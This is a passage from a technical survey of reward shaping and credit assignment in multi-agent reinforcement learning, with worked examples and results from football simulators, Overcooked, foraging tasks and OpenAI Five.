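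The best potential is the true value of each state. Lu and colleagues show that if $\Phi_i$ equals the value of the game to agent $i$ in equilibrium, the agent can judge an action by its immediate shaped reward alone. They add that a designer cannot calculate this value without a full model of the game. When a game has several equilibria, each has its own values, so the designer has to choose which one the team should aim for. Possession values from professional football may belong to a different equilibrium from the one a team of agents is converging to.

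The theorem compares policies by their exact expected returns, so it does not guarantee that a neural network will find the best one in a limited number of steps. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode, but a learner updates its policy from samples and a critic's imperfect estimates, and errors in those estimates may not cancel.

### Expected threat and image-based potentials in 11-a-side football

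Ma and colleagues tested potential-based shaping in full 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football. The learning program controlled all eleven players, and the task's own reward came only from goals. Each team trained for about 28 million steps against the simulator's built-in opponents, at an easy and a hard setting. They first trained three algorithms without shaping: MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the players one after another. They then added two kinds of potential to MAPPO.

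One potential was expected threat, or xT, which they calculated from the 2018 World Cup on a grid of 21 by 15 zones. The other came from pictures. At every step, the program drew the match as a diagram, with dots for the players and the ball, lines connecting the players in each row of the formation, and an outline of the area each team covered. CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, compared the diagram with a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." CLIP turns the image and the sentence into two lists of numbers, and the potential was the cosine similarity between them:

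$$\phi(s\mid l)=\frac{\langle \tau_I(s),\tau_L(l)\rangle}{\lVert\tau_I(s)\rVert\,\lVert\tau_L(l)\rVert}$$

where $\tau_I(s)$ is the list for the diagram of state $s$ and $\tau_L(l)$ is the list for the sentence $l$. The potential was high when the picture fitted the sentence, and the researchers set it to zero at the final step. After every 50 of the 300 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model received a replay and the training records and chose the next sentence from a list of seven.

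Against the hard opponent, the win rates of MAPPO, HAPPO and MAPPO with xT levelled off at about 15 million steps, and the team with image-based potentials ended with a clearly higher win rate. It also finished highest against the easy opponent, although the other three learned faster there. The researchers watched the teams that had stopped improving and saw one player dribble towards the goal while teammates ran to the opponents' sideline or gathered in a corner.

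The xT potential may have done little about this because it depends only on where the ball is. A player who makes a good run gets no feedback from the potential until the ball moves. The diagrams show every player's position, so the image-based potential can rise as soon as the formation improves.

But the comparison does not show that images make better potentials than xT. The image-based potentials had a weight of 0.5, while xT had a weight of only 0.02. A pass like Özil's, which raised xT by 0.081, would therefore have earned about 0.0016, a tiny fraction of the reward for a goal. Equal weights would not have been fair either, because the two potentials have different ranges. The researchers chose 0.5 after trying three values for the image-based potentials on the hard task, and a similar search might have improved the xT team. The sentence also changed during training, while the xT map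 stayed the same.

The win rate was low with a shaping weight of 1, and it was lower with a weight of 0.1 than with 0.5. None of these weights changes the equilibria, so the differences must come from how learning proceeds, and the designer still has to choose the weight carefully. Ma and colleagues suggest that at a weight of 1 the shaping reward drowned out the rare goals, and that at 0.1 it was too weak to guide the players.

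They also ran a smaller test on counter-attacks, in which the program controlled four players for up to 400 steps. The image-based potentials again led to higher win rates than MAPPO alone, with a larger advantage against hard opponents. All the curves in this test came from the same random seed, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs.

### How playing styles can differ

Ma and colleagues also trained teams with a single sentence throughout. The sentence about attacking produced a team that took many shots with a high success rate. The sentence about dribbling led to many passes, most of them successful. Sentences about defence and formation produced their own styles. Switching between sentences produced a more balanced team.

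This seems to conflict with the theorem, because the sentence should not affect how the finished team plays if the added reward does not change what is worth doing. One explanation is that football allows many equilibria. A team of passers and a team of dribblers may each be at an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the potential can influence which of the two a team reaches. Some styles may even be equally good, in which case the theorem does not determine which one the team learns.

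Unfinished learning is another likely cause. The opponents followed a fixed program and the eleven players shared one reward, so there was a highest return any team could reach. Teams with different expected returns cannot all have reached it. Those that fell short were either in a worse equilibrium or had not reached any equilibrium when training stopped. In the second case, a team's style may simply be left over from the guidance it received and could fade with further training.

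This gives a designer who wants a particular style only weak control. The potential influences how the team learns, but does not make the style more rewarding in the long run. If direct attacks bring more goals than patient passing, a team with unlimited training and good exploration would adopt them regardless of what the sentence said.

### Learning a dense reward from rankings

*ARMS*, which learns a dense reward by ranking recorded episodes, has a different guarantee. The learned reward replaces the task's own sparse reward instead of adding to it. According to the paper's theorem, if both rewards rank all trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) in the same order for each agent when the other agents' policies are fixed, the game has the same Nash equilibria under both rewards.

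The theorem assumes *deterministic dynamics*, meaning that the same actions in the same state always have the same result. An agent can then pick a trajectory by choosing its actions, so it only needs to know which trajectory is best. When results are random, the agent chooses between gambles, and a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to make that choice.

Suppose three trajectories have these values:

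| Trajectory | Sparse reward | Learned dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 |
| Best | 3 | 3 |

Both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order. Suppose the agent can either take the middle trajectory for certain or gamble on an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 1.5 under either reward. The middle trajectory is worth 1 under the sparse reward and 2 under the dense one, so the agent should gamble under the sparse reward and play safe under the dense one. A footballer faces this kind of choice between a safe pass and a shot that might miss.

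Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts the same number from all three values, so the gamble remains better than the sure result by 0.5. Ng and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Neither operation can change the relative distances between outcomes, as turning 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 2 and 3 does.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment and treats the other agents' behaviour as part of it, so the assumption holds only if those agents never choose actions at random. Agents training with PPO do choose at random. The ranking is also approximate in practice, because *ARMS* trains a network on pairs of 16-step segments and doesn't compare every pair of complete trajectories.

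### Reward without arrivals

The experiments used a grid in which 8, 16 or 32 agents had to reach their destinations without colliding, and each agent got a new destination when it arrived. Movement in this grid is deterministic. The task's own reward was 0.01 for each step onto the next waypoint of a planned route. To make this reward sparse, the researchers accumulated it and gave it to the agents every 20 steps.

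They compared the learned reward against no shaping and against a potential based on distance to the destination. The table gives the results for IPPO after training. The first three columns show the total waypoint reward, averaged over ten training runs. The last column shows arrivals per step across all agents in a test of a typical policy trained with the learned reward.

| Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | *ARMS* | Arrivals per step, *ARMS* |
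|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 0.010 |

The learned reward led to much higher totals than either alternative. The advantage remained when the researchers gave the reward every 10 or 30 steps, and disappeared when they gave it at every step. The distance potential helped only a little. It ignored obstacles, which covered 30% of the grid, so moving closer to the destination often led to a dead end.

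But the agents hardly ever arrived. With 256 steps per episode, 0.002 arrivals per step is about one arrival every two episodes for a whole team of eight. The agents had learned to move back and forth, collecting a waypoint reward on about half of their steps. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the agents repeated a few movements, the reward network learned almost only from those movements, and the resulting reward encouraged the agents to keep repeating them.

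The loop resembles the circling bicycle, since the agents were rewarded for stepping back onto the route and not penalised for leaving it. But moving steadily along the route would have earned a reward on nearly every step, so the agents had missed a better policy under the task's own reward. More exploration could help them find it. When the researchers raised the bonus for random behaviour from 0.023 to 0.35, arrivals with IPPO rose to 0.034, 0.031 and 0.118 per step for the three team sizes. For the largest team, that is about 30 arrivals per episode, or roughly one per agent. With MAPPO and eight agents, arrivals barely changed, from 0.003 to 0.005 per step.

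With the higher setting, the researchers also tested the teams on 50 new maps. Teams of 32 trained with IPPO on the learned reward had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the distance potential. *ARMS* interprets this as better coordination. That may be right, but agents that stay near one spot also collide less, and the published arrival figures cover only teams trained on the learned reward. The experiments therefore show that the learned reward helps agents collect waypoints, but not that it helps them reach more destinations.

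## Which agent in the team gets the reward

A possession bonus that suits a football team as a whole can give its individual players the wrong incentives. Suppose the designer gives 1 to any player who gains the ball and takes 1 from any player who loses it. After a tackle, the tackler's team is up 1 and the other team is down 1, as the designer intended. After a pass between teammates, the receiver is up 1 and the passer is down 1, so the team's total is zero. But if each player learns from its own reward, the passer learns that passing lowers its own reward by 1.

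Over a whole episode, the pass lowers the passer's return by less than that, because a player who keeps dribbling usually loses the ball too. At $\gamma=0.99$, losing it 20 steps later lowers the return by 0.82 instead of 1, so passing now is worse by 0.18. If the pass also raises the team's chance of scoring from 2% to 4%, and every player gets 1 for a goal, the better chance adds 0.02 to the passer's return, about a ninth of that 0.18. A player who can keep the ball until the episode ends never has the 1 deducted.

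Potential-based shaping would remove this advantage of holding on to the ball. If each player's potential is 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise, a player in possession also receives a penalty of 0.01 for every step it keeps the ball, and a penalty of 1 if it still has the ball at the end. Its discounted shaping reward then totals −1 whether it passes now, loses a tackle later or never gives up the ball. The passer still receives the full penalty of 1 at the moment of the pass, which may discourage a learner with an inaccurate critic from passing.

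A simpler remedy is to reward the team as a whole. *Diversity is Strength* does this for changes of possession, so a pass between teammates is neither rewarded nor penalized. The resulting agents won both the five-a-side and the 11-a-side tracks of a 2022 football competition, although their varied training opponents probably contributed more to that than this one reward did.

Teams can pass too little for other reasons. When Song and colleagues' trained teams played full matches, one key player dribbled through the defence and shot while the others mostly distracted defenders. They attribute this to training against a single fixed opponent, whose weaknesses the dribbler had learned to exploit.

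### One reward for everyone

If every agent receives the team's total reward, no agent can gain at the team's expense, but an agent that does nothing receives as much as the one that scores.

Suppose a striker playing alone scores in 10% of attacks. A second forward who had learned to coordinate with the striker would raise this to 15%, but its first attempts get in the way and lower it to 8%. Under a shared reward, the second forward earns 0.10 on average by standing still and 0.08 by trying to help, so it learns to stand still. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the same mechanism: once one agent has a useful policy, another agent's exploration disturbs it, and the shared reward discourages that exploration. The incentive is not distorted, since coordinating would give both forwards 0.15, but the second forward stops trying before it learns how.

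The problem also occurs among language models that train together, as with the lazy agent in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*.

One response is to reward agents for having an effect. In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) define laziness by how little an agent's actions change the world around it. They train a model to predict those changes, use it to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and add rewards for the effects agents have individually and together. Their method outperformed earlier ones on several tasks, including StarCraft battles and Google Research Football with sparse rewards.

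However, influence is also a proxy, and rewarding it can favour a centre-back who kicks the ball aimlessly upfield over one who holds a good position but changes very little. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stays closer to the team's aim by testing for a causal link between each agent's observations and the team's reward, and uses the result to penalise lazy agents.

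### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

A *difference reward* pays an agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it:

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the record of what all the agents did, $G$ is the team's result, and $z_{-i}$ is the same record with agent $i$'s actions removed or replaced by a default action.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never lived. They look for two properties in a private reward:

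- *Alignment*: a change in the agent's own behaviour raises its reward exactly when it raises the team's result.
- *Sensitivity*: the agent's own behaviour has a large enough effect on its reward to stand out from the effects of everyone else's.

Making the private rewards add up to the team's result is not enough, as the passing example shows. Wolpert and Tumer give another example, from road traffic. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, at a cost of 83 each. When a shortcut opens, each driver takes the route with the lowest cost to itself, and they end up paying 92 each. The group's cost is the sum of the drivers' costs in both cases. The example's road costs imply that a driver who gave up the shortcut would pay 93 instead of 92 but save the group 28, so no driver who considers only its own cost will give it up.

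A fully shared reward is aligned but not very sensitive, since each agent's reward varies with what all the others do. A difference reward is both aligned and sensitive. It is aligned because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change in that agent's behaviour changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. It is sensitive because most of what the other agents did affects $G$ and the subtracted term equally, and so cancels.

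The danger estimate in Gu and colleagues' defensive reward makes a convenient example, because a program can recalculate it with one defender deleted. In the four-cell case, a defender could press in midfield or drop back to cover the goal. Suppose that without this defender, the attackers' control of the four cells would be 0.60, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.75, which makes the danger 0.277. The team wants low danger, so the defender's difference reward is the danger it prevents:

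| The defender's choice | Danger | Danger without this defender | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press in midfield | 0.260 | 0.277 | 0.017 |
| Cover the goal | 0.182 | 0.277 | 0.095 |

Covering the goal lowers the team's danger by 0.078 and raises the defender's difference reward by the same amount. Suppose that as the defender drops back, a teammate slips on the far side of the pitch, out of the defender's reach, and adds 0.100 to the danger. The team's danger then rises from 0.260 to 0.282, so a shared reward falls even though the defender made a good move. The defender's difference reward still rises to 0.095, because the slip adds the same amount to both of its terms and cancels out.

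The second forward still gets stuck doing nothing under difference rewards. Standing still now earns 0 instead of 0.10, but that is still more than the −0.02 it earns for clumsy help. Difference rewards show the forward's own effect more clearly, but that effect is bad at first.

A program can calculate the reward from just the record and a formula for $G$. It edits the record and applies the formula again, without simulating how the match would have gone. This works for the danger estimate, but no formula can be used to determine from a match record whether a goal would have been scored without the left-back.

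In longer tasks, teammates react to what an agent does, so the subtracted term can come to depend on the agent's earlier actions. The agent's reward is then no longer aligned with the team's. Wolpert and Tumer restore the alignment by computing the subtracted term with both the agent and everything it affected removed. In their experiments on routing data through computer networks, they could only approximate this. Even so, the standard method, in which every router sends its data by the lowest-cost path, had costs per packet up to 32% higher than theirs.

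Some learning algorithms make a similar comparison internally. COMA, for instance, evaluates an agent's action against an estimate of the reward the team would have received had that agent acted differently. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is not reward shaping, because COMA leaves the reward unchanged.

### Adding potentials to difference rewards

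A difference reward measures how much an agent contributed to the team's reward, but it is zero most of the time if the team's reward is sparse. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards with potentials in two ways.

Their method CaP gives every agent the team's result and uses the result without agent $i$ as that agent's potential:

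$$G(s')+\gamma\,G(s'_{-i})-G(s_{-i})$$

Because the added part is potential-based, the game keeps its original Nash equilibria, and the designer needs no expert knowledge to build the potential. The other method, DRiP, adds a hand-made potential to the difference reward:

$$D_i(s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP to designers who need to preserve the original game's equilibria, and DRiP to those who want the best performance.

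They tested both on 100 agents choosing among five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/7}$, which is highest at seven visitors, and the team's result is the sum of the five sections' values. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of 10.30. Spreading the agents evenly gives 5.74.

If each agent's reward is the value of its own section, agents have a reason to leave the arrangement that is best for the team. An agent that moves from the crowd to a good section raises its own reward from almost zero to 2.55 but lowers the team's result by 0.02. Its difference reward for the move is −0.02, so an agent given that reward stays in the crowd.

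When the agents chose only once per episode, they performed worst when rewarded with the value of their own section, better with the team's result, and better still with difference rewards. DRiP performed best and reached its final performance 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone. However, its potential directed each agent to a section in roughly the best arrangement, so it already contained most of the solution. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections made the final result worse.

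Without added shaping, difference rewards sometimes do worse than individual rewards. In another test, four agents moved around a grid to observe four points of interest, and only the best view of each point counted for the team. On the largest grid, agents rewarded for their own observations did better than agents with plain difference rewards, probably because agents rarely got in one another's way. Adding a potential that encouraged agents to leave the centre improved the difference-reward team by 196% and made it the best-performing team.

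### Two cooks and a counter

Urgun and Gungor (2026) directly tested whether it matters which agent gets the reward in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. They used a kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two cooks. One cook, the supplier, has the onions and dishes and must pass them across the counter to the other, who has the pot. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, which the cooks split equally.

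The simulator's built-in shaping adds a reward of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the cook who performs the action, so the supplier gets nothing for passing an onion. Urgun and Gungor compared this with a version that splits every bonus equally between the cooks. They trained each version five times, for about 410,000 steps per run.

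| Shaping | Average delivery reward per episode | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bonuses to the acting cook | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Same bonuses, shared equally | 65.6 | 32.7 |

The cooks delivered more than three proper soups per episode with shared bonuses, but almost none when the same bonuses went only to the cook who acted.

Another flaw in the simulator's shaping is that it gives a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even though cooking can start before the recipe is complete. In a separate set of five runs with this shaping, the cooks delivered 407 soups over 150 test episodes, and every one was invalid. Of these, 386 contained a single onion.

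The bonuses explain why the cook at the pot might settle for single-onion soups. Before discounting, a three-onion soup earns it $3\times3+5=14$ in bonuses and 10 as its half of the delivery reward, for a total of 24. Three single-onion soups also earn it $3\times(3+5)=24$, and it can collect the first 8 after only one onion has arrived.

### Repairing the reward step by step

Urgun and Gungor then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair the simulator's shaping. They gave it the program that calculates the reward, the training records and a fixed set of measurements. For each measurement, the simulator replays a recorded moment twice, once with a cook performing an action and once with both cooks standing still. The cook's reward in the first replay minus its reward in the second shows whether the reward favours the action. This difference should be negative for starting an incomplete soup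 or picking up a worthless one.

The model used the gaps to choose which parts of the reward to change, and could test changes in short training runs. It wrote two new versions of the reward in each of two rounds. The version that brought the highest delivery reward in a full training run became the starting point for the next round. The table gives each version's gaps and the result of its single full run.

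| Version of the reward | Gap for invalid cooking | Gap for picking up an invalid soup | Delivery reward | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalties for invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: shared credit for placing ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
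| Round 2: pickup gap corrected and supplier credited | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Penalising the invalid events stopped the bad soups, but the cooks then delivered no soup. The penalties removed the reward for bad cooking without giving the supplier a reason to send onions.

The next version rewarded both cooks when a useful ingredient went into the pot, and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The delivery reward jumped to 110.7, even though the gap for picking up an invalid soup was still slightly positive. Correcting that gap made almost no difference. The last version also rewarded the supplier when its partner picked up a valid soup, and the delivery reward reached 128.7.

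The improvement from 111.3 to 128.7 could be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run. In five new runs, the final reward averaged 87.2, with a standard deviation of 27.4. A drop like this is common when researchers pick the best of several single runs and then repeat it.

To test whether sharing the credit mattered, Urgun and Gungor changed only who received the reward for placing ingredients. In the final reward, each useful placement earned the cook at the pot 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. In the control version, the cook got all 6, and the delivery reward fell from about 68 to 0.4, while useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. They replayed all 120,000 steps of the test episodes and confirmed that the team's total shaping reward was the same under both rules.

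This is strong evidence that how credit is allocated can decide whether two agents learn to cooperate within a given amount of training, but weaker evidence about what they would eventually learn. In the control version, the supplier still received 10 for every proper soup, so cooperation probably remained the better choice for both cooks. Urgun and Gungor did not train that version for longer to see whether the supplier would discover this.

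The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. The cooks learned with a form of MAPPO that estimates each cook's return from that cook's own rewards. An algorithm such as VDN, which trains on one team reward, would receive a reward of 6 for each placement under either rule, so the choice of rule would not affect what it learns.

Much of the gain came from splitting the simulator's bonuses equally. Training with the repaired reward averaged 21.6 more than training with the equal split, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.8 to 50.3, and the interval still included zero after twice as much training. Five runs per reward are too few to establish that the repair was worth the extra work in this kitchen.

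The measurements may have helped the language model find a good reward. Without them, the same model produced a reward that averaged 37.3. But Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

In another kitchen, where each cook had its own ingredients and serving counter, the model did almost as well without the measurements (372.1 on average) as with them (380.4). It had identified the problem with invalid recipes on its own. Both rewards did much better there than the equal split, which averaged 194.8.

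### Food that takes two to collect

In Urgun and Gungor's third task, a foraging game, a reward can mislead both agents even if it applies to them in the same way. The two agents had 50 steps to collect three pieces of food on a 10 by 10 grid, and both had to be next to a piece to collect it. The hand-made reward was the discounted change in distance to the nearest food. It is potential-based, but it can still mislead the agents during learning.

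Suppose two agents stand at positions 3 and 7 on a line, with food at 0 and 10. If each moves one step towards its nearest food, both earn a reward. But the agents are now further apart, and they need at least 8 steps to meet at either piece of food, up from 7. In the recorded games, agents earned an average of 0.056 for steps that took the team further from the food that both could reach soonest.

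| Reward | Share of food collected | Standard deviation between runs | Episodes with all food collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0.704 | 0.316 | 46.0% |
| Hand-made distance reward | 0.664 | 0.215 | 43.3% |
| Repaired reward | 0.882 | 0.069 | 75.3% |

The hand-made distance reward sped up learning, with an average return over training nearly twice as high as with the food reward alone. The final return was 0.04 lower, but this gap is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not show that the distance reward did lasting harm.

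The repaired reward penalized agents by 0.010 on average for steps that took the team away from a common target, and raised the reward for approaching one together from 0.031 to 0.086. Teams with this reward collected more food and varied much less from run to run. As in the kitchens, the researchers had to design the measurements for this task by hand, and they tested only teams of two. With more agents, it would be harder to decide which of them should share the credit for an event.

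### Paying only the nearest player

A designer can also use agents' positions to decide which of them gets a reward. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained two-a-side teams of simulated humans that had to control their own joints to run and kick. The players received rewards for goals, for the speed of the ball towards the opponents' goal, and for their own speed towards the ball. Only the player on each team closest to the ball received this last reward.

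If both players could earn the reward for moving toward the ball, one who ran upfield to receive a pass would forgo it. Both would therefore tend to chase the ball, leaving the rest of the pitch empty. Under the nearest-player rule, only the player closest to the ball can earn the reward, so the other loses nothing by moving somewhere more useful.

The rule did not prevent crowding at first. Liu and colleagues measured how often both teammates were within two metres of the ball when at least one was. This became more common during roughly the first 24 hours of training, as each player learned to get to the ball for itself. After about five hours, moving the ball to a new position changed a player's behaviour 40 times as much as moving its teammate did.

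The rule may have contributed, because the player further away can start earning the reward by overtaking its teammate. The players had also practised alone beforehand, in drills that rewarded them for running to the ball whenever they were away from it.

Later the players learned to divide the work. After six weeks of training, when at least one player was near the ball, both were near it less than 15% of the time, and the player without the ball often ran upfield before its teammate kicked it. The system also adjusted the weight of each reward during training according to match results, so the nearest-player rule may account for only part of the improvement.

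## Proxy rewards against a learning opponent

Most of the football teams described so far trained against an opponent that follows a fixed program. Many of the strongest systems instead use *self-play*, in which a team plays against copies of itself, older versions of itself or other teams that are also learning. The opponent adapts to what the team does. It usually receives the same proxy reward, so the two sides can find ways to collect it together.

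### When both teams profit

When goals are the only reward, a match is zero-sum. If each team acts as a single player, an equilibrium policy guarantees that team a minimum expected result, however the opponent plays. A proxy reward that both teams can earn at once removes this guarantee.

Suppose each team receives a reward of 0.1 whenever it gains the ball and no penalty for losing it. A team in possession can attack, which takes 20 steps and scores 10% of the time, or hand the ball to its opponents, which takes 5 steps. Either way, the other team has the ball next. The table gives the expected results over a 3,000-step match, without discounting. The last column adds a penalty of 0.1 each time a team loses the ball.

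| Team A | Team B | Goals | Rewards with the bonus alone | Rewards with bonus and charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacks | 7.5–7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Attacks | Hands over | 12–0 | 24 and 0 | 12 and −12 |
| Hands over | Hands over | 0–0 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

With the bonus alone, two teams that keep handing each other the ball are in equilibrium. If one of them attacked, it would win 12–0, but its reward would fall from 30 to 24 because attacks slow the exchange. The same holds for any bonus above about 0.067. Two attacking teams are also in equilibrium, but each earns only 7.5. A team that has learned to trade possession with a cooperating opponent loses 12–0 to a team that attacks.

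Subtracting each team's bonus from the other team's reward makes the two rewards always add up to zero, so the teams can no longer gain together. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other team does.

But the teams can still compete for the proxy reward instead of trying to win the match. Suppose the team with the ball receives $c$ at every step and the other team loses $c$. The team in possession can hold the ball, with a 1% risk of losing it at each step, or take a shot that scores 10% of the time and gives the ball away. If both teams always hold, having the ball is worth $50c$ and not having it is worth $-50c$. A shot therefore loses about $100c$ in proxy reward and gains 0.1 goals on average. If a goal is worth 1, neither team shoots once $c$ exceeds about 0.001. They fight for the ball and draw 0–0, even though the game is zero-sum at every step. Potential-based shaping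 avoids both problems, since it preserves the equilibria even when the two teams' shaping rewards do not cancel.

### OpenAI Five

The best-known system to subtract the opponents' reward from its own is OpenAI Five, which Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes gather gold and experience, fight, and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, mostly against its own latest version, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

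The designers set the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of the terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
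| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

The term for killing is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For instance, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending the gold.

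Every reward except the one for the result shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes played. A barracks has a larger nominal reward than winning the game, but after 30 minutes it is worth only about 1.3. The designers introduced this decay because heroes grow so powerful that, without it, the late game would produce most of the reward and the agents would neglect the opening. The decay also makes winning count for more relative to the proxies as the game goes on.

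To keep the game zero-sum, the program subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes collect gold at the same rate, none of them gains anything from it. A second adjustment, which the designers called *team spirit*, divides rewards within a team:

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. If one hero earns 1 and the others nothing, that hero receives 0.76 at $\tau=0.3$ and each teammate 0.06. At $\tau=1$ all five receive 0.2. The designers raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so that heroes first learned to fight from clear individual feedback and later worked for the team. In brief comparison runs, $\tau=0$ was best at the very beginning, but $\tau=0.5$ soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected $\tau=1$ to be best later, but these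 runs ended too early to test that.

They also trained a small-scale version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. The win-only agents reached 155. They needed far more experience than agents with the shaped reward and played the opening less well, but they learned to coordinate fights later in the game. Self-play probably helped, because a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself but would lose nearly all its games against a competent opponent. The proxies were therefore not essential for learning to play reasonably well, though it is unknown how far the win-only agents would have got with ten months of training on the full system.

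The shaped reward had faults that the subtraction could not remove. At one stage, all five heroes moved as a group in one of the map's three lanes and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less over the whole game, because the team lost the resources in the other two lanes. The designers began assigning heroes to lanes and penalising them for leaving, although a later comparison found that this helped little.

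Berner and colleagues found another gap between reward and winning by accident while debugging. Setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original, but the shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe training had missed this improvement because the reward hardly changed.

### Fixed opponents and populations of opponents

How well a proxy tracks winning depends partly on the opponent. A reward for defending far up the pitch would look like a good proxy against Google Research Football's built-in program, whose players often run offside, but could fail badly against a team that times its runs better.

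Testing at several difficulty levels does little to expose this because, as Song and colleagues point out, the level mainly changes how fast the built-in program reacts, not its strategy. Gu and colleagues' defenders faced this program at all three levels, so nobody knows how they would do against attackers with a different strategy.

An agent that plays only against its latest version can learn to beat that version and still lose to other opponents. In one five-a-side experiment, Song and colleagues trained a series of policies, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. The first policy beat the built-in program, and the second beat the first but lost to the program. The eleventh beat the program and every earlier policy. A designer who had stopped after the second policy and looked only at its win over the first would have concluded that the team was improving.

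Such cycles also make it hard to say which team is best. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained two-a-side football teams with simple simulated bodies and chose three of them as test opponents. The first team won or drew 59.7% of its matches against the second, the second won or drew 71.1% against the third, and the third won or drew 65.3% against the first. Yet the second team had the highest Elo rating of ten teams, and its rating implied that it would beat the first 62% of the time. A proxy tested against only one of these teams could look good or bad depending on which one the designer picked.

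The usual remedy is to train against varied opponents. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of itself, mostly those it still had trouble beating. *Diversity is Strength* uses proxy rewards to create the variety. Its main team trains with only a few rewards, for results, goals and changes of possession. Other teams, called explorers, train with different settings, and one of them receives an extra reward for holding the ball. The main team plays against the explorers, with more games against those it beats less often. A distorted reward can be useful here because an explorer that overvalues possession gives the main team practice against that style without distorting the main team's own reward.

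### Letting match results set the weights

A designer who does not know how much weight a proxy should have can leave the choice to competition. Jaderberg and colleagues introduced such a method in 2018 for a capture-the-flag video game, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to football. They kept a population of 32 agents and gave each one its own weights $\alpha_j$ and its own discount factors $\gamma_j$ for the separate rewards $r_j$. Each agent learns to maximise

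$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\sum_t \gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_j(t)\Big]$$

There are four rewards: scoring, conceding, running towards the ball, and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The weights change as follows:

1. Four agents drawn at random play two against two. Each learns from its own weighted rewards, and the result of the match updates the agents' Elo ratings.
2. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another chosen at random. If the ratings imply that the first would win less than 47% of the time, which is a gap of about 21 points, it receives a copy of the other's network.
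3. For each of its settings, including the reward weights, that agent then keeps its own value or takes the other's, with equal probability.
4. Each setting has a 10% chance of a further random change, on a scale of about 20%.

The agents' rewards need not be zero-sum, since all four players can be rewarded for running towards the ball at once. But the match results are zero-sum, and they decide which weights spread. In the earlier example, teams that trade possession draw 0–0 with each other. An agent with a smaller possession bonus would attack, beat them 12–0 and pass on its weights. This protection works only if such an agent appears in the population.

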